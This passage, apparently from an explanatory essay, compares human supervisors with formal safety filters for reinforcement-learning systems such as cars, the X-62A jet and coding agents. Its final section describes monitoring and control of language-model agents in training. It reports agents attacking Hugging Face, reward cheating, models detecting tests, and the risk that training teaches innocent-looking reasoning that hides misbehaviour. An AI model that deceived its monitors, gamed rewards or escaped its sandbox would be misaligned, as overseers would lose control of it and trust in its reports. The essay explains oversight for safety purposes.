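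The standard exact method for continuous systems, Hamilton-Jacobi reachability, has the same problem. For each state, it calculates the largest safety margin that the best possible driving could maintain. In the braking case, this margin is exactly h. For most systems, a computer has to compute it on a grid, and Oh and colleagues put the practical limit at about six continuous variables. With 100 values for each of six variables, the grid would have a trillion points. The car model in Kim and colleagues' highway test used eight variables, not counting any for other vehicles.

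*Unified Overview of Safety Certificate Functions* advises engineers to use exact reachability or hand-designed barrier functions when the system has few variables and known equations. These methods can sometimes handle a larger system if engineers split it into parts or simplify the model, which takes extra design work. For systems with many variables, the paper recommends training a neural network to approximate the filter, though the network can be wrong.

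### Checking a learned filter

A learned filter usually gives each proposed action a safety value and hands control to a fallback when the value drops below a fixed threshold. The values tend to be least accurate in situations that were rare in the filter's training data, and an exploring policy is likely to enter those situations.

In *Safe Control using Learned Safety Filters and Adaptive Conformal Inference*, Huriot, Tabbara and Sibai (2026) let the effective threshold change as errors appear. At each step, the software compares the value it gave to the last action with a new value calculated from what happened next. If the first value was too high, it records the difference. It subtracts a margin based on these past errors from each new value, and the learned policy keeps control only if the result still clears the threshold.

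The size of the margin depends on a number m, the share of past errors that the margin is allowed to leave uncovered. After each step, m changes by this rule:

m(t+1) = m(t) + λ(m* − e(t))

Here m* is the error rate the designer will accept, and λ sets how fast the filter adapts. e(t) is 1 if the latest error exceeded the margin and 0 otherwise. Suppose m* is 1% and λ is 0.05. An error that exceeds the margin lowers m by 0.0495, so the margin grows and the filter becomes more cautious. A step without such an error raises m by only 0.0005. These changes balance when one step in a hundred has such an error, so the long-run error rate settles at the target.

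Huriot and colleagues tested the method in two simulations of a car navigating from camera images. It led to fewer safety violations than a fixed threshold, especially in situations unlike those in the training data.

This soft guarantee is much weaker than a shield's. At ten decisions a second, a 1% error rate allows 360 errors an hour. Many would be harmless because the car may still have time to recover, but the rule limits only their long-run average, so several could occur in a row. The software also checks its first value against another value from the same neural network, so it can miss a danger that the network doesn't represent. Nothing certifies that the fallback is safe. The filter becomes more cautious after it makes mistakes, but on a public road the first mistake may be a crash.

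### Comparing the person and the filter

The harm-rate formula also works for a filter if we replace the supervisor's success rate, p_t × p_c, with the share of unsafe actions that the filter's model, specification and sensors cover.

In the earlier example, a policy took 10 unsafe actions an hour and its supervisor allowed 0.3 harms an hour. With the same policy, a filter that covers 95% of unsafe actions allows 0.5 harms an hour, even if it makes no mistakes on the actions it covers. If it covers 99.9%, it allows 0.01 harms an hour.

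Whether the filter or the supervisor is safer therefore depends on the setting. For a small robot among fixed pillars, an engineer can list nearly everything that could go wrong, so the filter should be clearly safer. For a car in a busy street, nobody has measured what share of harms a filter would cover. That share should stay about the same over a long, quiet shift, while the share a supervisor covers is likely to fall.

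| | Human supervisor | Formal filter |
|---|---|---|
| Foresight | Has to guess the policy's next action, but can often anticipate what other people will do | Receives the policy's next action in advance, but can anticipate other road users only as well as its model allows |
| Speed | 1.14 seconds on average for California's test drivers, with much slower responses at times | 3 to 28 milliseconds of computation in Kim and colleagues' highway test, plus delays in sensors and brakes |
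| Correctness | May choose the wrong manoeuvre or steer too far | Chooses a safe action if the model and sensor data are right, but may intervene needlessly |
| Unspecified harms | Can recognise some of them, at an unknown rate | Prevents them only by chance |
| Fatigue | Accuracy can fall noticeably within 40 minutes | None, although the model can become outdated |
| Cost | One or two people's wages for every hour of driving | Expensive to design and check, then cheap to run on many cars |

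## Can people and formal filters divide the job?

Developers can try to combine people and formal filters so that the person does only what people do well. For a vehicle, they can limit what it can do, let an automatic filter handle fast, well-understood dangers, have the policy ask for help, or move exploration into a simulator. Software agents need a different arrangement because thousands of them can act at once.

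### Limiting speed, place and force

The simplest way to help a supervisor is to restrict the operating envelope, meaning the speeds, places and conditions allowed in a trial. Kendall and colleagues did this with a private road and a 10 km/h limit. A developer can also derive the limits from the supervisor's response time.

For steering errors, the most useful thing to limit is sideways acceleration. A car moving at speed v on a curve of radius R accelerates sideways at a = v²/R. With a lateral margin d, its supervisor has √(dR)/v seconds before an equally sharp correction comes too late. Replacing R with v²/a gives

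latest time for the correction = √(d/a)

The speed cancels out, so if software keeps the policy's sideways acceleration below a fixed value, the supervisor has at least the corresponding time at any speed. The table assumes a margin of 1 metre.

| Limit on sideways acceleration | Latest time for the correction | Tightest curve at 50 km/h | Top speed round a 10 m corner |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 m/s² | 0.7 s | 96 m | 16 km/h |
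| 1 m/s² | 1.0 s | 193 m | 11 km/h |
| 0.5 m/s² | 1.4 s | 386 m | 8 km/h |
| 0.19 m/s² | 2.3 s | about 1 km | 5 km/h |

In the last row, the supervisor has 2.3 seconds to respond, which was enough for all but one response in 10,000 in the earlier rough calculation. A car with that row's limit could follow a gently curving main road, but it would have to take street corners at walking pace. If the limit applies only to the policy, the supervisor can wait slightly longer, because they can steer back more sharply than the policy steered away.

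A limit on steering doesn't help when the policy fails to brake for something ahead. The time the supervisor has to respond then depends on speed and distance, so the trial needs a speed limit too. Low speed also reduces the damage when the supervisor fails, since a car at 10 km/h has a twenty-fifth of the kinetic energy it has at 50 km/h. Small robots allow even more room for error. Hu, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Aware Active Learning Enables Continual Improvement in Autonomous Driving*, tested a wheeled robot indoors at average speeds of 0.35 to 0.46 metres per second. It would move about half a metre in the 1.14 seconds that California's test drivers took to respond on average.

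If the limits are tight enough, the supervisor hardly needs foresight, because a late correction still prevents most harms. The right correction is also easy to choose if the place is empty enough that stopping is always safe. But the supervisor still has to notice the error, and people stop noticing things during monotonous work such as watching a car drive slowly along an empty road for several hours.

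The policy also learns only what happens inside the envelope. A driving policy that has never exceeded 10 km/h has no data on skidding at 50 km/h. When the developer raises the limit, the policy enters unfamiliar states and the supervisor has less time to correct it.

### An automatic filter with a person watching

A developer who wants to keep the higher speeds can use a filter for dangers that develop too fast for a person to catch. The US Air Force tried this with the X-62A VISTA, a heavily modified two-seat F-16 that engineers can program to handle like other aircraft. The Pentagon's research agency, DARPA (2023), reported that three companies and the Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory flew their AI agents on it with a safety pilot aboard. The agents had learned to fly in simulators. DARPA had planned to test them on smaller aircraft next, but skipping that phase saved a year or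 more.

The X-62A made 21 test flights between December 2022 and September 2023, according to Defense News' *US Air Force stages dogfights with AI-flown fighter jet* (2024). On some flights, it flew mock dogfights against ordinary F-16s with human pilots. Two pilots sat in the X-62A's cockpit to monitor its systems and switch between agents.

The pilots had automatic help in catching errors. The aircraft has "safety trips", cut-outs that take control away from experimental software when the aircraft passes a set limit. Gray, a safety pilot, told The Air Current that the team left these in place and that they protect the aircraft very well. He said every test had counted as low risk, meaning no riskier than flying an F-16 normally.

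The pilots could also disengage the AI independently, but Edwards Air Force Base, where the flights took place, reports that they never had to during the dogfights. FlightGlobal reports that on a later flight, in May 2024, neither the safety pilot nor his passenger, the Secretary of the Air Force, touched the controls.

This is a good safety record, but 21 flights without an intervention give 95% confidence only that pilots would have to step in on fewer than about one flight in seven. No dangerous manoeuvre arose that required the pilots to act, so we can't judge from these flights how well they would have caught one. We also can't infer how often the safety trips activated, which we would need to know to separate the agents' contribution to safety from the filter's.

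The X-62A's pilots had an easier job than the driver of an exploring car in one important way, because their agents were trained in simulators and did not need to try random manoeuvres in flight. But the system kept changing. The Aviationist's *AI Flew X-62 VISTA During Simulated Dogfight Against Manned F-16* (2024) reports that the team changed over 100,000 lines of flight-critical software across the 21 flights, an average of about 4,800 lines per flight.

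In principle, a filter of this kind means that the supervisor doesn't have to respond quickly to harms that engineers can specify. The supervisor still has to recognise and correct the remaining harms, which are rarer and probably stranger. In the earlier example of 10 unsafe actions an hour, a supervisor who stops 97% allows 0.3 harms an hour. Adding a filter that stops 95% of the unsafe actions leaves 0.5 an hour for the supervisor. If the supervisor still stops 97% of those, harm falls to 0.015 an hour, a twentieth of what it was.

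But the supervisor now sees an unsafe action only once every two hours, and it is always one that the filter's designers failed to anticipate. If the supervisor stops only half of these, harm is 0.25 an hour, barely better than with no filter. If the supervisor stops fewer than 40%, harm is higher than it was with an attentive supervisor and no filter. That is a pessimistic case, and even then nobody should remove the filter. Uber had switched off the Volvo's emergency braking in Tempe, so there was no backup when the operator wasn't paying attention.

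A developer could reduce the problem by showing the supervisor each time the filter acts. A driver who sees that the filter has stopped the car from swerving four times in an hour has a reason to keep watching, even though none of those incidents needed a human response.

### Letting the agent ask

If the policy can tell when it needs help, the person no longer has to find every danger by watching. Plaut, Zhu and Russell's theory, which treats the supervisor as a mentor who can answer questions, shows what this requires. Its main assumption is "local generalisation": advice for one situation is nearly as good in a similar one. Write μ(x, y) for the chance of avoiding catastrophe when the agent takes action y in situation x, and m(x) for what the mentor would do there. Then for any two situations x and x′,

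|μ(x, m(x)) − μ(x, m(x′))| ≤ L × (distance between x and x′)

where L is a constant. If the mentor has shown the agent how to pass a parked van with a metre to spare, the same steering should be almost as safe with 95 centimetres.

Plaut and colleagues prove with a simple construction that this assumption is not enough by itself. They divide the possible situations into many small sections, and the safe choice between two actions in each section is independent of the others. An agent that has never asked for help in a section has to guess there. Each wrong guess carries only a tiny risk, but the risks accumulate.

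For example, with 10,000 sections, a million steps and L = 1, a wrong guess causes catastrophe with an average probability of 1 in 40,000. An agent that asks 1,000 questions leaves at least 9,000 sections unexplored and guesses wrong about half the time in them. Its chance of surviving the whole run is about 1 in 77,000, even though a mentor who knew the right actions would certainly survive.

The agent can escape this only if the mentor's behaviour follows some pattern simple enough to learn. Plaut and colleagues' algorithm keeps a list of candidate patterns and gives each a weight. It asks the mentor what to do at random moments, lowers the weight of candidates that don't match the answers, and usually acts on a candidate drawn according to the weights. Before acting, it looks for the most similar past situation in which the mentor took the action it is about to take. If that situation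 is too different from the current one, it asks the mentor instead. The weights limit how many mistakes the agent makes, and asking in unfamiliar situations limits how much harm each one can do.

The guarantee holds in the long run, but that can take a very large number of steps. If n numbers describe each situation, the bound on the share of steps on which the agent asks for help shrinks roughly as T^(−1/(4n+2)) over T steps. Ignoring constants, the bound after a million steps is 10% for n = 1 but 72% for n = 10. For the robot that Hu and colleagues tested, n was 58. These are worst-case upper bounds, and a real agent might ask far less often, but the theorem alone doesn't guarantee that a safety driver would rarely be needed.

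It also guarantees only that the agent becomes nearly as safe as its mentor. Plaut and colleagues write that it may be better to avoid applications for which no almost perfectly safe mentor exists. Their follow-up paper proves that such an agent can also earn high reward without anyone resetting the world after a mistake. They think this may be the first formal proof of its kind.

In an older, Bayesian approach, the agent keeps a set of possible models of the world and updates how likely it considers each one. Cohen and Hutter proposed a pessimistic version in 2020, in which the agent judges an action by the worst of the models it still finds plausible and defers to a mentor when its options look bad. Plaut and colleagues point out that Bayesian agents have two requirements that are difficult to meet: the set of models must include the true one, or something close to it, and the calculations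 must be feasible. An agent on a busy street is unlikely to meet either requirement.

### A trigger that measures danger

Hu and colleagues built a practical version for driving, called SAGE. A set of neural networks predicts what will happen over the next few steps. From these predictions, SAGE calculates a danger signal, which Hu and colleagues call fear:

F = βc + (1 − β)u

Here c is the predicted probability of a safety violation, u is how uncertain that prediction is, and β sets their relative weight. SAGE hands control to an expert when F exceeds a threshold. The threshold falls when recent predictions have been wrong, so the expert takes over sooner in situations the agent predicts poorly.

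Suppose c = 0.2, u = 0.6 and β = 0.5, so F = 0.4. If the threshold can vary between 0.3 and 0.7, the agent might keep control on a familiar road, where the threshold is near 0.7, and hand over after a series of surprises has lowered the threshold to 0.35. The expert then drives briefly, and the policy learns to imitate the expert's actions, especially those it estimates to be much better than its own.

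Hu and colleagues tested SAGE in simulated scenarios based on recorded Waymo data. They made some of these more dangerous by having other vehicles cut in or leave less room. On 100 scenarios kept back from training, the policies collided at these rates:

| Policy | Ordinary scenarios | More dangerous scenarios |
|---|---|---|
| SAC, standard reinforcement learning | 21.2% | 43.8% |
| FNI-RL, an earlier method with a danger signal | 12.4% | 29.0% |
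| SAGE | 8.8% | 13.2% |

SAGE's policy drove only slightly more slowly than the others. In a separate test, the researchers trained a car on one route for 1,000 episodes and then moved it to another. The danger signal and the number of handovers rose right after the switch, then declined as the car adapted. On the real robot, SAGE reached its goal in all 80 trials, while SAC reached it in 47.

These results suggest that asking at the right moments produces a better policy, but they are much weaker evidence that a human could answer in time. In the simulated experiments, the expert was another trained policy, which can take over immediately. A human needs time to react, so the car would have to detect the danger more than a second ahead. Predictions that far ahead are less accurate, so the car would have to choose between asking too late and asking too often. A slow vehicle can avoid this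 choice by stopping before it asks.

The agent also has to detect danger, and the method is most likely to fail at this step. If the networks confidently predict a clear road, c and u are close to zero, F stays below even the lowest threshold, and the agent never asks for help. SAGE measures uncertainty by averaging each network's uncertainty about its own prediction, so networks that confidently contradict one another still give a low value. The threshold responds to surprises only after they happen.

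Hu and colleagues acknowledge that the signal may be badly calibrated when sensors fail or a scene is highly unusual, and they say SAGE doesn't guarantee safety. In one of their simulated tests, for example, a pedestrian steps out from in front of a parked lorry that has hidden them completely. An agent that has never encountered this danger sees no sign of it until the pedestrian is almost in its path.

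A person therefore still has to watch for the dangers that the agent misses, and reliable requests for help may make that harder. If a car asks its driver for help at every difficult moment for a week, the driver will reasonably conclude that there is no danger when it doesn't ask. The Tempe operator, for example, responded to an alert but missed a danger that came without one. The agent's requests relieve the person of some of the work of recognising danger, but the person must still correct whatever the agent hands over, often with little idea of how the situation arose.

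### Exploring only in a simulator

Developers can avoid most of these difficulties if the policy explores only in a simulator and a fixed version drives on the road. Because the fixed version doesn't explore, the supervising driver can learn its habits and engineers can measure how often it fails. If it drives 300 hours without a failure, they can be 95% confident that it fails less than once in 100 hours. They have to start counting again when they release a new version.

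The supervisor can use foresight again, but must still recognise and correct errors. A policy good enough to leave the simulator may also fail so rarely that its supervisor becomes less effective, an effect Koopman and Osyk call the valley of degraded supervision.

The remaining failures will tend to occur where the simulator differs from the road. Suppose the simulated car can always brake at 7 metres per second squared, and the policy has learned to start braking 15 metres before an obstacle at 50 km/h. In the simulator, it stops with about a metre to spare. On a wet road where the car can brake at only 4 metres per second squared, it hits the obstacle at 31 km/h. The fault is easy to learn because it will recur on every wet road until someone corrects it.

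A developer can vary the friction during training so that the policy learns to cope with a range of surfaces. This technique, called domain randomisation, helps only with differences the developer has thought to vary. Other people's behaviour is particularly hard to vary realistically. In Hu and colleagues' test, SAC's collision rate doubled when the researchers made the surrounding traffic more aggressive. A developer who had tested it only in the ordinary scenarios would have badly underestimated that risk.

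Reinforcement learning can make such differences between simulation and reality worse by rewarding the policy for exploiting them. If simulated drivers always brake for a car that cuts in, cutting in is a fast and safe way to get ahead in simulation. The policy will learn to do it confidently, and on a real road the supervisor may have half a second to notice that the driver behind isn't going to brake.

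Plaut and colleagues argue that any sufficiently general agent will eventually encounter situations that were not in its training. For a fixed policy, the best response is to record these situations, recreate them in the simulator and train a new version there. The supervisor then has to relearn the policy's behavior only at each release, instead of every few minutes.

### When there are too many actions to watch

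Language-model agents that write code and use software tools also learn by reinforcement, but in very many runs at once. If 1,000 agents each act once every ten seconds, they take 100 actions a second. The overseer in Saunders and colleagues' Pong experiment needed 0.8 seconds per frame. At that speed, 80 people would have to work continuously to check every action, and a computer command is usually harder to judge than the position of a paddle.

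OpenAI changed its supervision of such training in the summer of 2026. In *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, it attributed the change to a security incident in which its agents attacked the AI company Hugging Face, and to early evidence that a forthcoming model might have critical hacking abilities. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) reports that the company stopped reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for deployment for two weeks while it strengthened its safeguards.

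In the new system, classifiers inspect the model's internal activity at every token (a word or piece of a word) it produces. They pass anything suspicious to automated investigators, which examine what the agent did and why. OpenAI aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes after a concern surfaces. If the alert is serious and staff can't establish within another 30 minutes that it is false, they are expected to pause the affected activity. The monitoring adds an estimated 20% to the computing cost of the activity it covers.

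On these targets, an hour could pass between the first sign of trouble and the pause. An agent that acts every ten seconds would take 360 actions in that time. A human response this slow could not keep a car on the road, and it protects a computer system only if something else prevents irreversible harm in the meantime.

OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published in September 2026, goes further. It proposes requiring developers to have structured safety documentation before they continue any reinforcement learning run on a frontier model (one of the most capable models). Ideally this documentation would amount to a safety case, which *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. Industries such as aviation and nuclear power already use safety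 cases. OpenAI calls full safety cases an aspiration and admits that making them as rigorous for AI will be hard, because new abilities emerge unpredictably as models improve.

According to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*, the guidelines rest on three kinds of protection:

- **Alignment training.** Developers should clean their training tasks so that agents don't earn reward for cheating, and penalise agents that try to exploit the test environment. They should also track whether models can tell that they are being tested.
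- **Containment.** Agents should work in sandboxes, which are isolated computing environments, and developers should repeatedly attack these themselves to find weaknesses.
- **Monitoring.** A live system should catch as many harmful actions as possible, alert a person on call and automatically pause the run before harm occurs. Developers should store records of what agents did where nobody can alter them.

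The automatic pause matters most for response time, because the response no longer depends on how quickly a person reads an alert. It also makes false alarms a burden. At 100 actions a second, agents take 8.6 million a day. A monitor that wrongly flags one harmless action in 100,000 would raise 86 false alarms a day, and reviewing each for half an hour would take 43 hours. Automated investigators can clear many of these first, but a person never sees any real danger they dismiss.

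The guidelines also address the risk that training favours errors the supervisor misses. Many models write out their reasoning before they act, and monitors can read it for signs of bad intentions. If the automatic graders that assign rewards could also read it, training might teach a model to write innocent-looking reasoning while still misbehaving. OpenAI therefore advises developers to hide the reasoning from the graders.

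The blogger thezvi, in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, was unsure the proposals would be enough, but thought that fully carrying them out would put the industry far ahead of where it is now. The proposals cover only reinforcement learning, so even a model trained safely needs other protections when people start to use it.

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) says the company has introduced safety cases and requires a safety review before a model moves from research to internal use, and again before public release. It also says responsible frontier training should have no live internet access. During training, OpenAI relies mainly on sandboxing and monitoring because it can't yet depend on the model's alignment to prevent harm.

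Under this arrangement, people no longer perform any of the three tasks for individual actions. Software monitors each step and can stop a run, while people decide whether the evidence justifies starting it, continuing it or giving the model more access. They have hours or days for those decisions instead of a second, but only while the sandbox contains the model.
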